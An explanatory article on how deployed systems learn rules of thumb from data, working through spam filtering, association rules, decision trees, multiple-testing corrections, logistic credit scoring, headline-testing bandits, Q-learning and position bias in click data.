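# How deployed systems learn rules of thumb from data, and what this means for the reasons behind their outputs

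## What is a learned heuristic?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort but isn't guaranteed to work in every case. For decades, programmers wrote the heuristics in their software by hand. A learned heuristic is instead derived by a training procedure from data or feedback, and kept because it predicted or scored well. Spam filters, credit scores, video recommendations and chatbots now depend on learned heuristics. These are all deployed systems, meaning that they are in real use and their outputs affect people or other systems.

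### Two spam filters

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes two e-mail filters he built, the first from hand-written rules. He read spam, looked for signs such as the opening "Dear Friend" or a subject line all in capitals, and wrote code to catch them. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But after about six months he still found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages, which most users mind far more than an occasional spam message.

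Then he let a program do the counting. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, and the program counted how often each word or scrap of code occurred in each pile. Suppose a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* ordinary ones. Leaving aside some limits for rare and extreme cases, its spam probability is

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

The 2 is a thumb on the scale in favour of ordinary mail, and Graham settled on it by trial and error. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

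*P* = (*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅) / (*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*₁₅))

The filter marks a message as spam if it scores above 0.9. Under this formula, two words that score 0.97 and 0.99 separately give 0.9997 together. Graham reports that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail, though he tested it only on his own mail.

"ff0000", the web code for bright red, was among the best signs of spam in the resulting table, as good as any pornographic term. The word "describe" appeared in none of the 4,000 spams, so it counted heavily against a message being spam. Graham had not thought of either sign himself. He wrote the counting procedure and chose the number fifteen and the threshold of 0.9, but the program calculated the weight for "ff0000" from the mail.

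Graham's spam filter illustrates most of the vocabulary of machine learning. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, such as Graham's counting. A model is what training produces for use on new inputs, here the table of words and probabilities and the formula that combines them. A feature is a property of the input that a rule can use; Graham's features were words. The target is the quantity that a model is trained to predict or maximise, such as the label "spam" or "not spam". The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the training data came, here one programmer's mail in 2002. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl" and "python". These names of programming languages were signs of real correspondence in Graham's mail, but they would not have been evidence either way in most other people's.

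Pattern recognition means assigning an input to a category, value or action using regularities found in earlier examples. Doing this well on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter to illustrate supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example.

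Graham chose words as the features for his system, whereas many current systems use neural networks, which form their own features from raw data. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the target. A language model is, in current practice, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Neural networks are harder to inspect than Graham's table, where anyone can look up "ff0000", because a network with billions of weights has no such row.

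### What people have meant by "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" is much older than machine learning and has somewhat different senses. In early artificial intelligence (AI), it meant a way to cut down a search. A program that plays chess or proves theorems faces far more possible sequences of steps than it could try. Hertwig and Pachur (2015), in *Heuristics, History of*, give the example of means–ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built into their General Problem Solver. This method compares the present state with the goal and works on the most important difference, then on the next most important. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later defined heuristics broadly, as criteria for judging which of several courses of action is likely to be most effective. Nilsson repeats Pearl's example of a shopper who presses the spot where a cantaloupe was attached to the plant and smells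 it. If the spot smells like the inside of the fruit, the melon is most probably ripe.

Geffner explains in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* that Pearl was chiefly interested in numerical heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining distance or cost. Pearl also showed that such estimates need not come from anyone's experience. They can come from removing some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the original. For a route planner, removing the constraint that cars must keep to roads leaves the straight-line distance. A machine can do this without human help, so a heuristic that nobody wrote is not necessarily learned. Pearl's method works from a description of the problem, and a person can see which constraint was removed, whereas Graham's table came from examples, without a description of spam.

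Psychologists used the word differently. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied mental shortcuts, such as judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, and documented the systematic errors that follow. From the 1990s on, Gerd Gigerenzer replied that simple rules can do as well as complex ones when they suit their surroundings. His best-known example is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness, a person using it checks cues, such as average temperature, in order of how reliable each has been, bases the guess on the first cue that separates the cities, and ignores the rest.

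Hertwig and Pachur report that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested take-the-best against other methods on 19 real data sets, estimating each method's settings on one part of the data and scoring its guesses on the rest. With only 3 to 10 objects to learn from, take-the-best was more accurate than linear regression, which weights and adds up all the cues, and naive Bayes, another statistical method that uses every cue. This is good evidence that ignoring information can help when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about systems that train on millions of examples. Take-the-best is also only partly learned, because a person designed its form and only the order of the cues came from data.

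In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) calls the use of heuristics principled when we can define precisely what we want to accomplish and have some reason to believe that, either for now or permanently, we cannot achieve it in all cases. Compilers, the programs that translate and analyse code, meet both conditions. Whether a given program will ever stop running is a precise question, and no algorithm can answer it for every program. Integer programming, the search for the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints, meets the second condition on weaker grounds, because computer scientists believe but have not proved that no efficient algorithm solves every case.

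Machine learning is in a similar position. Valiant applies the standard of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that, with high probability, the learner finds a rule that makes few errors on new cases from the same source. Researchers believe that for some sources of data, no efficient learner can meet this standard, so they compare learning algorithms on shared datasets to see which generalise best.

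Next-token prediction passes Valiant's test, because developers can state the target exactly and measure success on further text. Trust in the text's content has no comparable basis. People expect a language model's output to make sense in the world, but the model was trained for that much less directly. Valiant gives the example of two learned rules that are each 90% accurate. A conclusion that needs both should hold in at least 80% of cases, since the two error rates add up to 20% at worst, provided the mix of cases stays stable. He knows of no such guarantee for language models that reason by producing one piece of text after another. He proposes recoding text so that the relations in it become explicit. This remedy has not yet been tested at scale, but his diagnosis does not depend on it.

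Graham's filter also passes this test. The user decides what counts as junk, and one person may welcome a message that another considers junk, so no rule based on wording alone can be right for everybody. But the test only shows whether some heuristic is appropriate, so even a filter that threw away half of a user's legitimate mail would pass.

Valiant applies the word "heuristic" to learning algorithms themselves. The European Commission uses "classical heuristics" for methods that apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. It places systems based on them, such as a chess program with a hand-made way of scoring positions, outside the legal definition of an AI system. The term "learned heuristic" matches neither usage, because it refers to the rule that training produces, such as the weight on bright red. A good learning algorithm can still produce a poor rule if the data are poor.

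### Thermostats, fridges and homes

Many automatic devices contain no learned rules. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, sorts technologies by how far they can respond to their environment without human intervention. A water tap does nothing until someone opens it. A simple thermostat measures the temperature and switches on the heating at a set threshold. Hildebrandt calls this a minimal type of agency, meaning only goal-directed behaviour. A smart thermostat also changes its behaviour according to a profile of the household, built from how people have set it before.

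Hildebrandt's lowest level, logic-based systems, includes the simple thermostat and a fraud detector that follows a decision tree its designers set in advance. These systems are deterministic and in principle explainable, although a large tree in a complicated environment can make the correct explanation hard to reconstruct. She classes the smart thermostat as a machine learning system, along with facial recognition, machine translation and voice assistants. These systems rely on statistical correlations and improve at a specified task through feedback. Above them she puts multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, each with its own goal or script, and together produce behavior that no single script specifies. A smart fridge is a single agent, but a smart home full of interacting devices is better described as an environment that people live in.

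Learned heuristics enter at the middle level, and they can spread through the highest one, where an outcome may depend on several learned rules and how they happened to interact. Hildebrandt does not present the scheme as final. Her smart thermostat keeps adjusting while in use, but the weights of many deployed models stay fixed once training ends, and the Commission accordingly treats adaptation after deployment as optional in its definition of AI. A model with fixed weights no longer acquires new rules, but it still runs on the ones it learned.

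### How AI came to run on correlations

The pioneers of AI expected to discover the principles behind vision or language and then use them to build machines, much as space engineers use physics. From the late 1990s, researchers in one area after another gave up on this approach. In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Nello Cristianini (2019) traces today's data-driven AI to three choices, each of which saved a great deal of effort but caused problems later.

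Researchers chose to use correlations rather than causal models. Two things correlate when knowing about one helps to predict the other, whereas one causes the other when changing the first would change the second. Bright red text correlates with spam but does not cause it, because changing a message's colour would not change whether it is spam. The red text and the sales pitch share a cause, the sender's wish to get a stranger's attention. Similarly, Graham found that the word "republic" scored high as a sign of spam because of fraudulent business offers from Nigeria, and then helped to catch an unrelated spam. He thought this was not entirely a coincidence, because dubious offers often involve poorer countries, which are more likely to have "republic" in their official names.

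Counting messages can show what share of those with red text are spam, but not what would happen if someone changed the colour. That share is enough for a spam filter as long as senders keep their habits, but not once they react to the filter or somebody wants to know what to change to get a different result. Relying on such statistics spared developers the enormous work of understanding the problem. Machine translation, for example, once needed elaborate rules of grammar and meaning, but by the late 2000s it ran mostly on huge tables of memorised phrases. According to Cristianini, the later drawback is that users can hardly find out why a machine decided as it did.

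Statistical methods need many examples, and examples made for the purpose are expensive. So researchers used data that already existed as a by-product of other activities, such as web pages and search queries. Data mining, the search of large stores of records for regularities that nobody specified in advance, works well on such data. But the data reflects the habits of the people who produced it. A program that learns the meaning of "nurse" or "pilot" from everyday usage also learns the gender stereotypes associated with those words.

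Designers still had to tell the system what counts as success. Users dislike filling in ratings, so designers recorded what people did and took it as a sign of what they wanted. This is implicit feedback. It relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people care about, such as clicks in place of satisfaction. Cristianini objects that a click may reveal a weakness as easily as a preference, and the system cannot distinguish the two. Even Graham's design used some implicit feedback. He proposed a "delete-as-spam" button, which is explicit feedback, but all other mail would count as legitimate, including spam that the user deleted in the ordinary way.

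Cristianini's account is an interpretation of the field's history. He thinks that without the turn to correlation, researchers would still be struggling to write rules that tell a cat from a dog. Developers have since taken the first two choices much further by training language models on vast amounts of existing text. They have partly changed course on the third, since they now also train these models on explicit examples of human preferences, as Valiant mentions.

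To judge a learned heuristic, one therefore needs to know how the rule arose, why it should carry over to new cases, and what it implies about the reasons for an output. For the weight on bright red, the first two questions are which procedure and which mail produced it, and why it should still work on messages written after the counting stopped. The question about reasons is harder, because "it contained red text" may correctly explain why the filter discarded a message without being much of an objection to the message. This difference matters more when the output is a refused loan and the law may require the lender to give reasons.

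## How does data mining turn records into rules?

Paul Graham decided in advance that his program would count single words and predict spam. Data mining often starts with fewer of these decisions made. A supermarket may want to learn from its receipts which products sell together, without having particular products in mind. A program can search the receipts for such patterns, but a shop with 1,000 products has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Counting them all takes a long time, and with so many combinations, some will appear to sell together by chance.

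### Which products sell together

An association rule has the form "if a basket contains X, it also contains Y", where X and Y can each be one product or several. Suppose that of 1,000 baskets, 400 hold bread, 200 hold butter and 150 hold both. Three numbers describe the rule "butter, therefore bread":

- Support is the share of all baskets that contain both products: 150/1,000 = 0.15.
- Confidence is the share of butter baskets that also contain bread: 150/200 = 0.75.
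- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain bread: 0.75/0.40 = 1.875.

A rule's confidence can be misleading without its lift. If 750 of the 1,000 baskets held bread, a confidence of 0.75 would only mean that butter buyers buy bread as often as everyone else, and the lift would be 1.

The reverse rule, "bread, therefore butter", has a confidence of only 150/400 = 0.375. But its lift is 0.375/0.20, which is 1.875 again. Writing lift in terms of probabilities makes the reason plain:

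lift = *P*(X and Y) / (*P*(X) × *P*(Y))

Lift stays the same when X and Y are swapped, so we can't use it to tell whether butter leads people to buy bread, bread leads them to buy butter, or people planning breakfast buy both. The rules "butter → bread" and "bread → butter" do have different confidences, but only because more baskets contain bread than butter. To find out whether cheaper butter would sell more bread, a shop has to try cutting the price.

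*Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) presented Apriori, a method for finding every rule that meets a minimum support and a minimum confidence chosen by the user. Every basket that holds bread, butter and jam also holds bread and butter, so the larger set can't be more frequent than the smaller one. Once a set falls below the minimum support, the program can therefore ignore all larger sets that contain it.

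Agrawal and Srikant illustrate this with four receipts for products numbered 1 to 5: {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {2, 5}. A set of products counts as frequent if it appears on at least two receipts. The program first counts single products and drops product 4, which appears only once. It then counts the six pairs of the remaining four products and drops {1, 2} and {1, 5}. Only one triple, {2, 3, 5}, contains only frequent pairs. The program counts it, finds it on two receipts, and stops because there are no larger candidates. In total, it counts 12 of the 31 possible sets.

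The program builds each new round of candidates by joining frequent sets that differ only in their last item. It then deletes any candidate with an infrequent subset. For example, joining {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5} gives {1, 3, 4, 5}. If {1, 4, 5} was not frequent, the program deletes this candidate without reading the receipts. This can save a lot of time. On 100,000 artificial transactions with an average of ten items each and a minimum support of 0.5%, Apriori took 15.3 seconds, while SETM, an earlier method that built its candidates while reading each transaction, took 1,878.

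Turning frequent sets into rules needs only division. The sets {2, 3, 5} and {2, 3} each occur twice, so the rule "2 and 3, therefore 5" has a confidence of 2/2, or 1. {2, 5} occurs three times, so "2 and 5, therefore 3" has a confidence of 2/3.

Apriori is guaranteed to find every rule above the two thresholds, but the rules are heuristics and do not combine as logical rules do. Agrawal and Srikant point out that "X, therefore Y" and "Y, therefore Z" can both pass the confidence threshold while "X, therefore Z" fails. Suppose 10 baskets hold saffron and 9 of those also hold rice, while 100 baskets hold rice and 90 of those also hold chicken. Then "saffron, therefore rice" and "rice, therefore chicken" both have a confidence of 0.9. But the 10 rice baskets without chicken may include all 9 that hold saffron, in which case at most one of the 10 saffron baskets contains chicken. Valiant's bound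 of 80% for two rules that are each 90% accurate doesn't help here, because it is based on errors over all cases, whereas confidence is based only on the baskets to which a rule applies.

### Splitting loans into groups

Apriori returns every pattern above its thresholds, but a lender who wants to predict defaults needs a single model for that one target. A decision tree is one of the easiest models to read. It applies a test to the case, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a prediction.

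To choose a question, the training program measures how mixed a group is. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the group with outcome *i*. Take eight past loans, of which four were repaid and four ended in default. Each share is one half, and the entropy is 1 bit, the highest value possible with two outcomes. Now split the loans by whether the borrower had missed a payment before. Suppose the four borrowers without a missed payment include three who repaid and one who defaulted, and the four with a missed payment include one who repaid and three who defaulted. Each group has an entropy of

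−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75) − (0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.811 bits

The average after the split, weighted by group size, is therefore also 0.811. The question reduces the entropy by 0.189 bits, which is its information gain. The program calculates the gain for every available question and picks the question with the highest. This method is itself a rule of thumb, because it looks only one question ahead and so can miss a pair of features that determine the outcome together but are useless separately.

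The program then repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the borrowers without a missed payment, a question about income might separate the one defaulter from the three who repaid, which would reduce that branch's entropy to zero. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, as Michalski and Kaufman explain in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* (1997). One path here would be "if the borrower has never missed a payment and earns more than 30,000 a year, predict repayment".

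However, half of that rule is based on a single defaulter. A program that keeps splitting until every group is pure will learn coincidences. It could even split on the loan's reference number, which would put each loan in its own group and achieve the full 1 bit of gain, but wouldn't help the lender assess the next applicant. This is called overfitting, and the usual defence is pruning, in which the program grows a large tree and then cuts back some of its branches. A simple way to choose which branches to cut is to test the tree on loans kept out of training and replace a branch with a single prediction if that causes no more errors.

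Webb (2007) notes in *Discovering Significant Patterns* that when a program builds a tree, several questions often score equally well and the program must choose among them arbitrarily. If "rents a home" had split the eight loans as well as "missed a payment", either could have ended up at the top of the tree. An applicant might then get a different rule, and sometimes a different decision, although the records gave no basis for choosing between the questions. Webb adds that people may prefer one model for reasons the program doesn't take into account, such as the cost of measuring a feature or a law against using it.

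Some simple relationships also require complicated trees. Suppose borrowers default if A and B are both true, or if C and D are both true. Two short rules can express this, but a tree that begins with A has to test C and D in two places, once where A is false and once where A is true but B is false. Kaufman and Michalski, in *From Data Mining to Knowledge Mining*, warn that trees can become very complex even when the relationship is conceptually simple, and that simplifying the rules taken from a tree can require a lot of computation.

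Other programs learn if-then rules directly. In an example from Kaufman and Michalski, the program AQ21 learned to recognise one computer user among several. One rule has four conditions: the current window was opened no more than three hours into the session, its title contains no name of a system program or function, the user has at most seven active processes, and the user has opened at most 16 windows in the session. The first condition alone fits 368 training records of this user and 8,340 of other people. All four together fit 65 of this user's records and none of anyone else's. Conditions that are each weak evidence can therefore combine into a precise rule, at least on the training data. The rule covers only part of the user's behaviour, so the program needs further rules for the rest.

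### How far one question can go

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested how much this extra structure adds. For each feature, his program, 1R, makes a rule that predicts the most common outcome for each of the feature's values. It then keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading tree program of the time, on 16 data sets of 47 to 8,124 records each. For each data set, he trained both programs on a random two thirds of the records, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged the results over 25 such splits.

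The one-feature rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. The gap falls to 3.1 points if the data sets on chess endgames and soybean diseases are left out. The trees were also simpler to use than they looked. Their longest paths averaged 6.6 questions, but a typical case needed only 2.3.

The gap in percentage points can mean quite different things, as four of Holte's data sets show. The second column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome.

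| Data set | Always guessing the most common outcome | One-feature rule | C4 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

In the votes data, one feature accounts for nearly all of the tree's accuracy. For breast cancer, the one-feature rule is less accurate than always guessing the most common outcome, and the tree is barely more accurate than that guess, so the small gap between the two methods mostly means that neither learned much. In the thyroid data, the gap is 1.9 points, but the simple rule makes about three times as many errors as the tree.

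Holte acknowledged that some problems are hard, such as predicting the structure of proteins and judging chess positions from low-level features. He also checked whether researchers had made his data sets artificially simple, and found reason to think so for only two, chess and soybean, the two on which 1R did worst. Nine of the others were known or very likely to be typical of problems that arise in practice. His results are good evidence about tables of records whose columns people chose because they expected them to matter, but much weaker evidence about photographs, where you can't tell from any single pixel whether there is a cat.

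*The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* (Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten, 1995) also calls the method surprisingly effective, but finds weaknesses in how it divides numbers such as age into ranges and how it handles missing values. 1R treats "missing" as another value of a feature. If doctors order a test only for patients who already look ill, a rule could then predict good health from a missing result, and it would be relying on the doctors' judgement. Dividing numbers into ranges risks overfitting, because very narrow ranges can fit the training data perfectly. Holte therefore required most ranges to contain more than six examples of the same class, or more than three in the smallest data sets. He also had to delete features by hand from two data sets because they caused the same trouble as the loan's reference number.

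### Patterns that arise by luck

Statisticians usually judge a pattern by its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if no real link existed. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. This threshold may be tolerable for one planned test, but a shop that tests all 499,500 pairs of its 1,000 products would expect about 25,000 pairs to pass even if no two products were related.

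The risk grows quickly with far fewer tests. If each of *n* independent tests has a probability κ of passing by luck, Webb gives the chance of at least one false discovery as

1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ

With κ at 0.05, this probability exceeds 50% after 14 tests and 99% after 100. Data mining involves far more tests. In *Discovering significant rules* (2006), Webb describes a retail data set with 16,470 products, for which there are about 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules with up to five products on the left side and one on the right.

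Webb generated 100 data sets, each with 10,000 records of 100 yes-or-no values set at random, so any rule found in them had to be false. He asked a program to find up to 1,000 rules in each data set. It returned the full 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 5% level. The highest confidence was 0.618, although the true figure for every rule was 0.5.

Setting a high minimum support and confidence would not reliably remove such rules. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, consider 1,000 records divided equally between two classes. A rule that applies to 5 records and is right every time has a *p*-value of 0.062, and one that applies to 200 records and is right 55% of the time has a *p*-value of 0.133. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but thresholds strict enough to exclude both would also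 discard many real rules.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For the shop's 499,500 pairs, a *p*-value would have to be below about 0.0000001. This keeps the risk of even one false discovery at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are related to each other. The number of tests should include every rule the program could have chosen from, because picking out the promising ones first and correcting only for those would leave most of the search uncounted. The stricter threshold also rejects weak but real patterns.

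Another remedy is to hold back part of the data. The program searches one part for rules and tests the ones it finds on the other, so the correction only has to cover those. If it finds 10,000 rules, the threshold is 0.000005, no matter how many candidates it searched. But each stage has fewer records, which makes real patterns harder to detect.

A third method shuffles the outcomes among the records many times, which destroys any real link, and measures how strong the best accidental rule tends to be. It accounts for overlap between rules, so it can set a less strict threshold than Bonferroni, but it needs much more computation.

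Liu and colleagues compared the three methods. Nobody knows the full set of true rules in real data, so they created 100 artificial data sets of 2,000 records and planted one real rule in each. The rule applied to 400 records and was right for 60% of them, against 50% expected by chance. Without any correction, the program always found the planted rule along with false ones. Bonferroni found it in 44 of the 100 data sets and shuffling found it in nearly all. Holding back half the data did worse than either. Shuffling could take tens of times as long as Bonferroni. The strength of the pattern mattered more than the choice of method. When the planted rule was right 70% of the time, every method found it, and at 55% no corrected method did.

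Researchers have softened these trade-offs somewhat. Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, used different thresholds for different parts of the search, which increased the number of discoveries without loosening the overall limit on false ones. Analysts can also limit the expected share of false rules among those they accept, instead of the chance of accepting any false rule. Liu and colleagues consider this suitable for exploration, where somebody will check the candidates afterwards. It is harder to defend when a system acts on the rules automatically.

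Some useless rules pass statistical tests because they add an irrelevant condition to a real rule. Suppose people who buy tea buy coffee unusually often, and footwear has nothing to do with either. "Tea and footwear, therefore coffee" then has the same true confidence as "tea, therefore coffee", so it also passes a test against the overall rate of coffee buying. Webb uses this example to argue that a program should compare each rule with simpler versions of it. Otherwise a shop could receive thousands of variations on one discovery, and a customer could get an explanation that includes an irrelevant purchase.

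All these methods guard against accidents of the sample. Whether a real pattern will continue to hold for new cases is a separate question.

### Adding up weak rules

A lender could keep a list of if-then rules, but borrowers often match several that point in different directions. Logistic regression, a common method for credit scores, gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Here is a small invented example for predicting default, in which each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not:

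*z* = −2.2 + 1.0 × (missed a payment) + 0.9 × (has another loan) + 0.8 × (new job) + 0.6 × (large loan for the income)

The formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. An applicant with none of the four features has a predicted risk of about 10%, and one with all four about 75%. Each weight acts like a weak rule. A missed payment multiplies the odds of default by *e*¹·⁰, or about 2.7, whatever the other features are, but is never enough by itself to predict default.

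Graham's spam filter has the same structure. If we convert each word's probability *p* into the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), his formula adds the results. But he calculated each word's number separately, by counting, whereas logistic regression adjusts all its weights together. A simple training procedure starts with every weight at zero, so its prediction for the first loan is 0.5. If that loan defaulted, the error is 0.5, and the procedure adds a small fraction of the error to the weight of every feature the borrower had. It repeats this over many loans until the weights settle. Because the weights are adjusted together, each one depends on which other features are in the model. If the lender adds a feature such as "missed a phone bill", which often accompanies a missed loan payment, the procedure may split the weight between the two. The weight on the missed loan payment would then fall,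 even though borrowers' behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, which means a *z* above zero. With these weights, it refuses applicants who have at least three of the four features. If an applicant has exactly three, removing any one would reverse the decision, so each could equally be called the reason. An applicant with all four would still be refused if any one were removed, so telling them "You were refused because you missed a payment" would be misleading.

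Four if-then rules can still express this model, one for each set of three features, but this approach soon becomes impractical as features are added. With 30 equally weighted features, any 15 of which are enough for refusal, the list would have 155,117,520 rules. Michalski and Kaufman complained that regression can fit a curve to data but cannot produce a qualitative description of the regularity. The lender can still print all 30 weights on one page, and anyone can check the sum. But in a neural network, most of the features that go into the sums have no name like "missed a payment".

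## How does a system learn rules from the results of its own actions?

Apriori, decision trees and logistic regression all learn from existing records. A news site that has just published an article has no records of how readers respond to its possible headlines, and it can only get them by showing the headlines to people. A system in this position can use reinforcement learning, in which it takes an action, receives a reward (a number that measures how good the result was) and adjusts its later choices. The system's choices determine what data it gets. For example, a lender that refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50% never finds out which of those applicants would have repaid.

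### Choosing a headline

The US publisher Upworthy tested several headlines for each article it published between 2013 and 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives the results for an article about fracking in New York. A headline about the state's water supply got 15 clicks in 2,675 showings, or 0.56%. One that promised readers a way to help in under five minutes got 19 in 2,639, or 0.72%. One that presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to fracking got 34 in 2,734, or 1.24%. Upworthy could have expected about 100 clicks instead of 68 if it had used the Yoko Ono headline throughout, but it needed the test to learn which headline got the most clicks.

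This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Exploration means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation means using the one that looks best so far. To keep track of how well each headline does, a system can use a running update:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Suppose a headline has had 1 click in 99 showings, so its estimate is 0.0101, and the next reader clicks. With a step size of 1/100, the new estimate is 0.0101 + 0.01 × 0.9899 = 0.02, the same as 2 clicks divided by 100 showings. A step size of one over the number of showings therefore gives the ordinary average. A constant step size gives more weight to recent results, which is useful when a headline's appeal changes. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline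 Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the click rates of winning headlines on Yahoo's front page differed by 12% on average between the first hour and later.

The system also needs a rule for choosing which headline to show next. Always showing the one with the highest estimate is risky, because a good headline can get few clicks at first. The Yoko Ono headline is the best, with a true click rate of 1.24%, but it has about a 29% chance of getting no clicks in its first 100 showings. Its estimate would then be zero. If another headline had even one click, that headline's average would stay above zero, and the system would never show the Yoko Ono headline again.

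Thompson sampling avoids this by accounting for the uncertainty in each estimate. For each headline, the system keeps a curve showing how plausible each possible click rate is. After *c* clicks and *n* showings without a click, this curve is the distribution Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n*). For each reader, the system draws one random value from every curve and shows the headline with the highest value. After 100 showings without a click, the Yoko Ono headline's curve would still average about 1%, so the system would still show it sometimes. As results accumulate, the curves narrow and the weaker headlines appear less often.

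At the time, Yahoo showed all headlines equally often for an hour and then used only the winner. That first hour accounted for 24.36% of all showings. In a simulation based on Yahoo's real click rates, Mao and colleagues found that Thompson sampling, updated in batches, got 3.69% more clicks. The analytics service Parse.ly also uses the method in its headline tool, which Radke (2025) describes for customers in *How Headline Testing works*.

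A contextual bandit learns which options suit which readers. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested one on more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page. It got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that didn't use information about readers and articles.

News goes stale within a day or two, and Ye and colleagues warn that a bandit with few readers can settle on a worse headline. They therefore tried to predict the winner with language models. Their best model, a version of Llama-3 trained further on Upworthy's results, picked the winning headline in 46.86% of tests. They then used its predictions as a bandit's starting estimates, which the bandit could correct using clicks. This got 6–7% more clicks than an ordinary bandit when there were few readers and 2–3% more when there were many. Newer language models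 may predict better than those of 2024, but the bandit would still need clicks to correct their mistakes.

Upworthy's readers saw only the headline, and sometimes a picture, before deciding whether to click, so the quality of the article could not affect the reward. A system trained on these clicks would learn what makes people open an article, but not whether they were glad they opened it.

### Actions with delayed effects

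A misleading headline may win a click today but drive the reader away next month. A simple bandit credits each action only with its immediate reward, so it cannot learn this. Q-learning instead estimates the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*):

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* is the step size, *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the next situation. The "max" is the highest current estimate among the actions available in *s*′. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

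Suppose the current value is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best next value is 3 and the step size is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next value is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the current value. The new value is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. With a discount of zero, the formula is the same as the running update for headlines.

Repeating this update carries information backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. Suppose three moves in a row lead to a reward of 10, and all values start at zero. With the same step size and discount, the first attempt raises only the last move's value, to 1. The second attempt raises the middle move's value to 0.09, and the third raises the first move's value to 0.0081. After many attempts, the first move has a high value, but the table of values doesn't record which later reward that value came from.

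The designer's choice of discount can determine which rule the system learns. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value, and one sixty steps later for less than 0.2%. If each step is a day, the system will give almost no weight to losing a reader in two months. The "max" can also cause errors. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is often too high, for the same reason that the best of many rules found by data mining often looks good partly by luck.

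### Correcting clicks for position

Search engines also learn from clicks, which Cristianini describes as a cheap proxy for satisfaction. But people tend to look at the top of a list first, so a result's clicks depend partly on where the engine put it. This is position bias. A simple model of it is

*P*(click) = *P*(relevant) × *P*(examined)

where the second probability depends only on the position.

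Suppose item A gets 30 clicks in 1,000 showings at the top of the list, where everyone looks, and item B gets 20 clicks in 1,000 showings lower down, where only half of users look. By raw clicks, A leads by 3% to 2%. But only about 500 people saw B, and 4% of them clicked, so B should rank above A. An engine that relies on raw clicks would leave A at the top. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because after a million showings of each, A would still lead by about 30,000 clicks to 20,000.

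*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this by dividing each click by the chance that the user looked at that position. A click on A counts as 1 and a click on B counts as 2, so the totals become 30 and 40. The method estimates these chances by swapping the top result with a randomly chosen lower one for some users. A result is equally relevant wherever it appears, so if 10% of users click it at the top and 5% click it in fifth place, people look at fifth place half as often.

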